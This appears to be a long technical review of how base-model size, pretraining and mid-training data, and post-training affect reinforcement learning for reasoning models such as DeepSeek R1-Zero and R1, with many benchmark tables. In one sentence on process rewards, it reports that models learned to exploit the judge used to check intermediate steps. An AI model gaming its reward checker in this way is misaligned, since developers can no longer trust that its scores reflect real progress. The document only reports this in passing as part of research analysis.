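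The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard for the model, which is never true. Suppose V3 had a 0.312 probability of solving each question in one half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average would still be 0.156, but only about half of the groups would contain a correct answer. For a given average, unequal difficulty always lowers this share, so 93% is the maximum.

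A more serious problem is that AIME was the test set, not the training set. A model that almost never solves an AIME problem may often solve easier ones, learn from those, and then do better on AIME. The training signal depends on the model's coverage of the training questions.

### What the theory adds

The floor on computation that Foster and colleagues proved has the form

computation ≳ min{C, exp(R/β)},

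where C is the coverage coefficient, R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base. The second term limits the cost because a penalized model has only so much reason to favor a rare answer. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal model can make an answer at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the base does.

The proof uses a question with a single good answer, to which the base model gives very little probability. An algorithm can try different parameter settings until one favors this answer, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters. Otherwise, it has to sample about C answers from the base model to find the good one. The result applies to models in which only the final layer can change, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut when all the layers are trained.

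Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm that reduces the computation required by exploring one token or one step at a time. Under a further assumption about the ideal model, its computation depends on the base model's coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. If a solution has ten crucial tokens and the base model gives each of them half the ideal probability, the ratio of ideal to base probability is 2 for any one token but 2^10, or 1,024, for the whole answer.

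Size isn't part of the definition of C, so the theory supports DeepSeek's conclusion only if larger models have better coverage. Chen and colleagues supply part of the argument for this. Let D be the gap between the base model and the distribution its training text came from, measured over whole answers by KL divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). They prove that the share of answers that are at least N times less likely under the base model than under that distribution is at most D / (ln N − 1). For N = 1,000, this limit is 34% when D = 2 and 17% when D = 1. Larger models usually predict text better, which lowers D and therefore the limit.

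The limit is too loose to predict much about long solutions, because D adds up over tokens. A gap of 0.01 per token gives D = 10 for a 1,000-token answer, and the limit then exceeds 100%. Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than this limit implies, and without the dependence on length. These results assume that good answers to the task are reasonably common in the distribution behind the training text, and adding parameters doesn't make them more common there.

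### Changing coverage without changing size

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one exact sentence, a misquoted line from the film *Forrest Gump*, with no partial credit. They trained each model once as it was and once after fine-tuning had made the line more likely. The table shows how often the models produced the line.

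| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Fine-tuned, before RL | Fine-tuned, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest model learned nothing, because it never produced the line and so never earned the reward. The smallest succeeded once it had about an 8% probability of producing the line at the start. When the researchers instead trained the models to avoid the line, all four stayed at zero. Coverage mattered more than size on this task. But reciting a sentence is an artificial test, and solving a hard problem may require abilities that a small model lacks, whatever its starting probability.

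The second task was a single problem from AIME 2025, given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. When the reward depended on the final answer, the model's success rate rose only from 3.9% to 10.2%. Success on the movie line had risen from a similar starting point to almost 100%, so the starting probability doesn't fully predict what reinforcement learning will achieve.

Partial credit raised the success rate to 92.2%. The researchers had a second language model look for five key steps of the solution and reward each one it found. This fits the theoretical result on exploring step by step, because the model no longer had to find a complete solution before it could learn anything. If partial credit works more generally, reinforcement learning may still work on a base model that is too weak for R1-Zero's recipe.

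Giving such credit across thousands of problems is much harder. Clay and colleagues wrote their reward for one problem whose solution they knew, and measured success on that same problem. DeepSeek also tried rewarding intermediate steps and gave up. Its researchers found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that models learned to exploit the judge used to check them.

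### Small models that did learn

The strongest evidence against a simple size requirement is in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper, which reports a reinforcement learning run on Qwen2-Math-7B. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, before o1 came out, so its training data couldn't have included worked reasoning from models like o1. After about 10,000 updates, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same model scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

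Qwen2-Math, a 7B model, improved substantially on the test where DeepSeek's earlier 7B model had not, so seven billion parameters can't be too few in themselves. Qwen2-Math specialized in mathematics and may also have trained for longer than the DeepSeek model, so its data or the training recipe could explain the difference. The results still support a weaker claim about size, since Qwen2-Math's 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

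Zeng and colleagues made a broader comparison, training ten base models by GRPO with the same settings, except for simpler prompts and easier problems for some of the weaker ones. Each model trained on only about 8,000 problems. In the table, the average covers six mathematics tests, and the AIME scores are means over 32 attempts.

| Base | Average, before | Average, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
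|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
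| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

All ten models improved on average, including the one with half a billion parameters, but four stayed below 1% on AIME. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 28.4% to 78.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and doubled its score on MATH, yet the run would have looked like a failure on AIME alone. DeepSeek used AIME as its main test when its small models failed, so it may have missed similar improvements.

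Qwen2.5-7B started at 0.3% on AIME. If it had trained on problems that hard, fewer than 5% of its groups of 16 sampled answers would have contained a correct one. Instead it trained on MATH problems, many of which it could already solve, and reached 15.6% on AIME. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training fails unless the difficulty of the problems matches what the base model can already explore.

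Size helps within a family. Qwen2.5's final AIME score rises from 0.7% at 0.5B to 27.2% at 32B. But scores vary almost as much among the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from 0.2% to 24.0%.

Some smaller models also learned to check their own work. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers in which the model verified a result or went back to try another approach rose from almost zero to about half. Self-checking also became much more common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, but not in Mistral-7B, whose longer answers turned into gibberish in several languages, similar to the repetition DeepSeek had seen in its small models.

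### A gradual advantage instead of a threshold

If reinforcement learning needed a minimum size, one would expect a point below which models barely learn. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found no such point when they trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on mathematics. They fitted the share of held-out problems that a model still got wrong, L, with

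log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

N is the number of parameters, and X is the amount of training data or computation. The slope k measures how fast a model learns, because doubling X multiplies its error by 2^(−k). k grows with N but never exceeds K_max. It is half of K_max for a model with N₀ parameters and 90% of K_max for a model nine times as large.

The curve fitted both base and post-trained versions closely, and the smaller models' results predicted how fast the 72B model would learn. Learning speed improved less with size beyond 32B. With the same amount of computation, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model at first because it could take more training steps.

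*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for larger models on tasks that take many steps and use outside tools. A 7B model learned faster and more steadily than the 3B and 1.5B models under every reward tested. The 1.5B model struggled to start learning when the only reward was for completing the whole task, as one would expect if it rarely succeeded by chance.

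Tan and colleagues found that the same formula fitted post-trained Llama 3 models of 1B to 70B, and they take this as a sign that the scaling depends more on the optimization process than on the particular base. That seems too strong, because two families can improve along curves of the same shape and still end up far apart. The largest Llama peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, against about 59% for the largest Qwen, and the formula can accommodate such a difference through E(N), which is fitted to the results.

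Results also depend on the training recipe. In *DAPO* (2025), plain GRPO on the Qwen2.5-32B base reached 30% on AIME 2024. A series of changes raised this to 50%, above DeepSeek's 47% and with half as many steps. The last change, which replaced groups of sampled answers that were all correct or all wrong, raised the score from 42% to 50%. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a simple version of PPO beat DeepSeek's result from the same base in a tenth of the steps. Because the recipe can change the score by 20 points on a single base, a failed run on a small model is weak evidence that the model was too small.

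### Reinforcement learning against distillation

DeepSeek also argues for large bases by comparing two ways of improving a smaller one. It trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, producing Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. It also fine-tuned the same base on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

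| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Distilled 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test, with the largest gap on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous computation and may still not match distillation from a larger one. The better results from *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* suggest that reinforcement learning could take this base model above 47.0%, but the 50% that *DAPO* reached is still more than 20 points below the distilled model's score.

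The comparison also shows that a model doesn't need to be large to use long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 55.5% on AIME, more than the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached only 24.0% when Zeng and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, although they used far fewer problems. A small model can evidently learn to reason well by imitating good solutions, but it may not have enough coverage to find them through its own sampling.

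The most defensible version of DeepSeek's view is that size matters mainly for discovering solutions. Distillation still requires a strong base, because the solutions have to come from some model, and in DeepSeek's case that model had 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's researchers expect that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger bases and more reinforcement learning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since extended the approach to a trillion parameters.

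## The view that training data matters more than size

DeepSeek's researchers also attribute R1-Zero's success to its base model's training data, an explanation that has little to do with size. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, and the team did not deliberately add synthetic text. The corpus contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the researchers infer that the model had seen many examples of worked reasoning. They think this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose from. Some web pages also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from them.

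On this view, a base model is ready for simple reinforcement learning when its training text already contains the behaviors to be reinforced. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are useful for testing this because they are about the same size but respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. Two groups trained Llama on new text and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

### Behaviors that training can reinforce

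Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the models' answers to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle:

- Verification is checking a result, for example by noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high.
- Backtracking is abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is starting from the target and working back to the given numbers.

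Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen verified its work, backtracked, set subgoals and reasoned backward from the goal much more often than Llama. About 30 steps into training, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, with more verification and backtracking. Llama did little of either throughout training.

A behavior's starting frequency matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in rewarded answers. Each step used 256 puzzles with four answers to each, for a total of about 256,000 answers over 250 steps. A behavior found in 1% of answers would appear about ten times per step. One found in 1 of 100,000 answers would appear two or three times in the whole run, and some of those answers would be wrong.

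To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, using behaviors the researchers chose. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. When they included all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two declined.

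Two control sets contained no reasoning, only an empty space or placeholder tokens of matching length. Llama primed on these finished at 30% to 35%, about the same as without priming, so longer answers alone didn't help. Another set, whose solutions showed the right behaviors but reached wrong answers, worked as well as correct solutions. This is good evidence that Llama had lacked a way of searching, not knowledge of arithmetic. However, Countdown is a favorable task for this finding, because anyone who can add and multiply will often succeed by trying and checking. Backtracking is less useful on a geometry problem if the model doesn't know the theorem it needs.

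Priming is itself post-training, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing the pretraining data. They started from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages in which verification and backtracking were rare. From it they made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviors and one with almost none, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. Llama matched Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the rich set, while the other set helped little.

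Llama's size, the amount of text and the format were the same in both cases, so this is clean evidence for the data view. The main weakness is that Qwen-2.5-32B was prompted to include the behaviors when it rewrote the rich set. Llama may therefore have learned partly from a larger Qwen model rather than from human writing on the web. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) objects that interventions of this kind have used small datasets and narrow tasks.

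### Mid-training Llama on mathematics

In *OctoThinker*, Wang and colleagues changed Llama's training data on a much larger scale. Plain Llama had ended up repeating itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, while Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer. The researchers mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens of various mixes and applied reinforcement learning after each. In the table, "web text" means MegaMath-Web-Pro, a filtered and rewritten collection of mathematical web pages. Long solutions are those that may include reflection and backtracking.

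| Mid-training mix | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, another set of mathematical web pages | Marginal gain, with repetition up to the limit |
| Web text | Large gain |
| 90% web text, 10% short solutions | No better than web text alone |
| 89% web text, 10% short solutions, 1% instruction-following examples | Better than without the instructions after 200 steps |
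| 90% web text, 10% long solutions | Better than web text alone, but with sudden collapses |
| 89% web text, 10% long solutions, 1% instruction-following examples | Better after 150 steps, but still collapsed |

More mathematical data was not enough, since the FineMath model failed in much the same way as plain Llama. Long solutions helped most but made training unstable, so the simple recipe needed some adjustment even with better data. The researchers wrote a more explicit prompt and raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

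In a longer mid-training run, checkpoints at 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same on ordinary tests, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. Evidently, a base model's test scores don't always reflect everything that affects how well it will train.

Wang and colleagues first trained their final models on 200 billion tokens, nearly three-quarters of them from mathematical web pages. They then continued training on three versions of a 20-billion-token dataset, one with long solutions, one with short solutions and a hybrid with both. Llama-3.2-3B's average on four mathematics tests rose from 10.6% to 21.7% in the first stage. The second stage raised it to 23.5% with long solutions, 25.5% with short ones and 27.3% with both.

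After reinforcement learning, the long version became the best of the three and matched Qwen2.5-3B, while the other two did slightly worse, especially on hard problems. Among the 1B models, though, the long version was slightly worse than the others, so a model may need to be above a certain size to benefit from long solutions.

Mid-training thus closed the gap with Qwen in mathematics at 3B parameters. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning behaviors were responsible, because the model also learned a lot of mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems rose from 30.5% to 56.0% in the first stage, before any reinforcement learning.

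### How much exposure is enough

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, which gave them complete control over the training data. The problems were set in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems of 2 to 20 operations in one context, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then covered both contexts equally.

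Reinforcement learning did not transfer the models' skills to the second context when that context made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. At 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. Model size was the same in every run, so the difference came from the data, and a small number of easy examples was enough. The 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to real language models, which are much larger and learn from much messier text. On a more ordinary corpus, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that extra mathematical pretraining data increased the gains from reinforcement learning more than a larger model did.

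Simple examples may not be enough if the model has never seen them combined. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on synthetic tasks that required several skills in sequence. Some checkpoints could perform every skill reliably but still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of examples that combined the skills was enough to get training started. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' earlier result, since their models had already seen long solutions in the first context. Qu concludes that the purpose of mid-training is to put a model in a state from which reinforcement learning can work.

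### One recipe on ten base models

Zeng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of base models, and all ten of their models improved on average. Their results also show how much the model family matters. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a higher mathematics average than Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B models from DeepSeek and Mistral. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Mistral-Small-24B, although the Mistral model gained more (22 points against 15). Zeng and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's pretraining used a lot of synthetic data, and that its base models already follow instructions and reflect on their answers.

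The weaker families improved mostly on easy problems. Llama-3.1-8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B from 21.2% to 75.0%, but they reached only 23.0% and 15.8% on the competition problems of MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B started at 88.2% on GSM8K and made most of its gains on harder tests, going from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH-500. This is partly because the weaker models were trained on an easier set of problems. The harder set wouldn't have helped Mistral-7B, though, because its training collapsed on those problems.

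Answers became longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's stayed about the same length while its scores rose. Its context window was only about 4,000 tokens, and it was already good at the kind of problem used in training, so longer reasoning may have had little benefit.

Longer answers didn't always come with new reasoning behaviors. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, behaviors such as verification were common from the beginning and barely changed. Counting words such as "wait", as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, can miss changes in these behaviors. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, these words stayed rare throughout training, but checking and backtracking became more common, according to GPT-4o's analysis of the answers.

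These results complicate the claim that a base model must already show the right behaviors. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked its work at first but learned to, so the base must have been capable of the behavior but didn't need to show it often. Llama-3.1-8B also learned to check its work but made no progress on AIME, so the behavior wasn't sufficient.

Training before reinforcement learning can also make a base model worse. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction set, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The final average score was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 fine-tuning steps, 38.9% after 200 and 34.0% after 4,000. Fine-tuning on about 15,000 short mathematical solutions also lowered the final score and made verification rarer. Priming had the opposite effect on Llama, probably because the priming examples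 showed backtracking, which is rare in ordinary answers.

### Whether larger models need targeted data

Those who emphasize size can reply that a larger model may learn the same behaviors from less targeted text, since it has more capacity to learn patterns that are rare on the web, such as backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues found some support for this in Llama-3.1-70B, which showed more of the four behaviors than Llama-3.2-3B. However, it still did little backtracking, and Qwen-2.5-3B outdid it on all four, so being more than 20 times as large didn't make up for the difference in training.

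In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven base models with 3B to 24B parameters on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. Model size made little difference to the mathematics scores afterward. The average over three tests was 46.6% for a 3B model from IBM's Granite family, 48.8% for an 8B Granite model and 47.0% for Mistral-Small-24B.

Zeng and colleagues also tested three of these families and sizes, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows Zeng and colleagues' scores after reinforcement learning without this mid-training, and Runwal and colleagues' scores after mid-training without reinforcement learning.

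| Base | MATH-500, RL only | MATH-500, mid-training only | AIME 2024, RL only | AIME 2024, mid-training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.8% | 70.7% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 73.5% | 0.2% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 70.6% | 80.8% | 13.1% | 32.9% |

For the two smaller models, reinforcement learning alone scores far below mid-training. For the 24B model, it comes within about 10 points on MATH-500, as one would expect if larger models depend less on targeted data. But the two groups tested their models under different conditions, and Mistral-Small is newer than Mistral-7B, so its pretraining data may well be better too.

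Runwal and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on four bases of 7B to 8B. Three stayed near zero on AIME, and the Granite model finished about 37 points lower in mathematics than its mid-trained version. This comparison probably overstates the need for mid-training. The mid-trained Granite model had solved each of the mathematics problems exactly once in 16 attempts, so they were far too hard for the plain bases. Zeng and colleagues had already shown that training fails on such problems. A fairer test would match the problems to each model and include the 24B base, where the gap should be smaller if the argument about size is right.

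### Effort removed or effort moved

Reinforcement learning from a base model removes the need for the human-written answers and rankings that InstructGPT used. But if it works only after careful mid-training, much of the effort may have moved to an earlier stage.

The compute in *OctoThinker* gives an idea of the scale. Each step of reinforcement learning used 128 questions with 16 answers to each. Over 400 steps with the rising length limit, this comes to at most 3.2 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of reinforcement learning, in equivalent mid-training tokens, as

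T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L,

where N is the number of questions, r the number of answers to each, and L their length. By this formula, the 3.2 billion tokens cost as much as about 5.3 billion tokens of mid-training. The actual mid-training used 220 billion, or about 40 times as much.

Much of the mid-training text also resembles post-training data. Wang and colleagues' instruction-following examples came partly from *Tülu 3*'s fine-tuning data and UltraChat, and some of their long solutions were distilled from reasoning models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, graded sample web pages to train a filter and rewrote the pages that passed. The largest mathematics dataset in *PRISM*, with about 36 billion tokens, is called Nemotron Post-Training. Reinforcement learning on such a model skips supervised fine-tuning only if training on this data counts as pretraining.

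A stronger teacher isn't always necessary. Before reinforcement learning, the model in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained on solutions it had written using a variety of strategies. Its average pass@64 over several tests was 48.1% with this stage and 44.2% without it. The gain is modest, but it can't be due to distillation from a better model.

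Mid-training also accounted for more of the improvement than reinforcement learning did in *PRISM*. The averages in this table cover mathematics, code and science.

| Base | Before | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2% | 29.5% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2% | 25.1% | 35.1% |

The "before" scores are probably too low, because base models often fail to format their answers properly. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.5% in this study, 13.6% in Zeng et al. and 20.8% in Wang et al., where the prompt included four examples. Part of the gain from mid-training may therefore have come from learning to format answers.

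The choice of data also mattered more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Adding science data in mid-training typically raised the final average by 3 to 6 points, while adding it in reinforcement learning changed the average by less than 2. Granite-3.3-8B scored 52.9% on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond with science data in mid-training only, compared with 35.5% with none in either stage.

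A higher final score doesn't prove that mid-training makes reinforcement learning more effective, because a mid-trained model also starts with a higher score. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model began about two points ahead on a software engineering test and was still ahead after 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Neither model improved much in so short a run, so the result shows only that the mid-trained model kept its lead.

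Reinforcement learning can partly make up for missing mid-training, but perhaps only on the tasks it trains on. *MidTool* (2026) reports that models without mid-training on tool use started with much lower rewards and eventually almost caught up. They still did worse on three tests outside the training environment, so training reward alone could understate the value of mid-training.

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between the two stages. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy for problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while 80% was better for much harder problems. On the hardest problems, combining both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%, so some of the budget is better spent on preparation even when exploration matters most.

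Simpler post-training saves effort for people who download a model, but the developer still has to prepare the data and train the base model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts typical mid-training at 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. The developer pays for this once, and anyone who downloads the model can then get good results from a short run of reinforcement learning. The work of preparing examples has largely shifted from contractors, who wrote answers, to developers, who filter, rewrite and generate text.

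R1-Zero fits this pattern less clearly. If DeepSeek's account of its training data is accurate, the company did not deliberately train its base model on synthetic solutions. It did pretrain a very large model on a corpus rich in mathematics and code, some of it written by other companies' models, so others may have unknowingly done part of the preparation.

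## The view that post-training still does much of the work

R1-Zero came close to the best reasoning models of its time in mathematics, but DeepSeek didn't think it was good enough for ordinary users, so the company trained another model, R1, from the same base in four stages. Critics of minimal post-training consider this typical. They agree that a strong base matters, but they think a short post-training process brings out only part of what the base could do, and that the rest takes much more training.

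### Tests with objective scores

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA mainly by asking which answers people preferred. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tasks with objective scores. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasingly large sets of examples, starting with 100. The training data covered grade-school mathematics (7,500 examples), questions that require combining several facts (2,700), programming (10,000) and following instructions (two sets, of 5,000 and 15,000).

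Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D according to a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b),

with a different b for each model and task. Doubling D therefore always multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b). If b were 4, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by a factor of about 1.8. This can't go on forever, because accuracy stops at 100%, but the models kept improving well past LIMA's 1,000 examples. Harada and colleagues later found no consistent advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000, but they used general instruction sets, whereas these examples each taught a particular skill.

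The better base models performed better at every amount of data. Within the Llama families, the 70B models also gained more from additional examples than the small ones did, which is some evidence against the idea that a strong base makes extensive post-training unnecessary.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers using the judging prompt from *LIMA*.

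| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA (combining facts) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This makes the results from small training sets that are based on preference tests look much weaker, at least for tasks with a correct answer.

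The accuracy gap is less clear evidence that the task examples taught new mathematics. Zeng and colleagues measured 39.7% on GSM8K for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning. If Llama-3-8B was similar, it could already achieve most of the 46.5% before fine-tuning, and LIMA's examples were poor at eliciting that ability.

To separate style from reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers of the base model and of versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. So the hypothesis seems right that a few examples can teach style, but wrong if it means that they are enough for everything else.

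Raghavendra and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended. The base model answered 8 direct questions about them correctly. After fine-tuning on unrelated questions that required combining facts, it answered 32 correctly, although the fine-tuning had included nothing about the events. They then taught both models the new facts and report that the fine-tuned model used them better. The jump from 8 to 32 fits the opposing view at least as well, since the base model must have known or guessed more than its answers showed.

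### Elicitation can take a lot of work

Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tülu 3*, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests such as MT-Bench, but points out that these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of thought and do better on a range of reasoning tests, and Lambert doesn't think "superficial" reasonably describes that.

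Lambert nonetheless believes that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviors the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving everything around them. His own group raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. However, Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training, so this example may not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

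Lambert, like Zhou and colleagues, traces most abilities to pretraining, but disagrees with them about how much effort it takes to bring those abilities out. If Lambert is right, a base model can already have nearly all of these abilities and still need a long post-training pipeline.

### What DeepSeek added to R1-Zero

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this happened because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages and no reward favored using only one. The reasoning was also hard to read, and the summary after it gave only the final answer. The model was weak at tasks other than reasoning, such as writing and answering open-ended questions.

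DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, keeping a checkpoint after each stage:

1. SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples produced Dev1. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and filters kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produced Dev2. An additional reward equaled the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language.
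3. SFT on about 800,000 examples produced Dev3. About 600,000 were filtered reasoning solutions sampled from Dev2, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1. Rules scored the reasoning tasks, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on general questions.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
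|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
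| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Dev1 scored 59.0 on AIME, below R1-Zero's 77.9, but it was fine-tuned from the base model, which had started at 15.6. The lower score therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged R1-Zero. A few thousand examples produced a large gain over the base model, although R1-Zero had to find the solutions first. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap between Dev1 and R1-Zero to the small size of the cold-start set.

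The simple recipe was enough for mathematics and science questions whose answers a rule can check. After all four stages, R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on GPQA Diamond and CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. On the two preference tests, where no such rule exists, R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero, and its largest gains over Dev3 came from the stage that used learned reward models.

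The pattern has exceptions. IF-Eval checks by rule whether an answer meets constraints such as a word limit, yet R1-Zero did badly on it, presumably because its training concentrated on reasoning problems and didn't use such checks. R1-Zero was trained on programming problems with test cases, but R1 still beat it by 16 points on LiveCodeBench, so R1's longer pipeline improved more than the presentation of code answers. The gain on Aider-Polyglot was even larger, partly because the third stage added software engineering examples.

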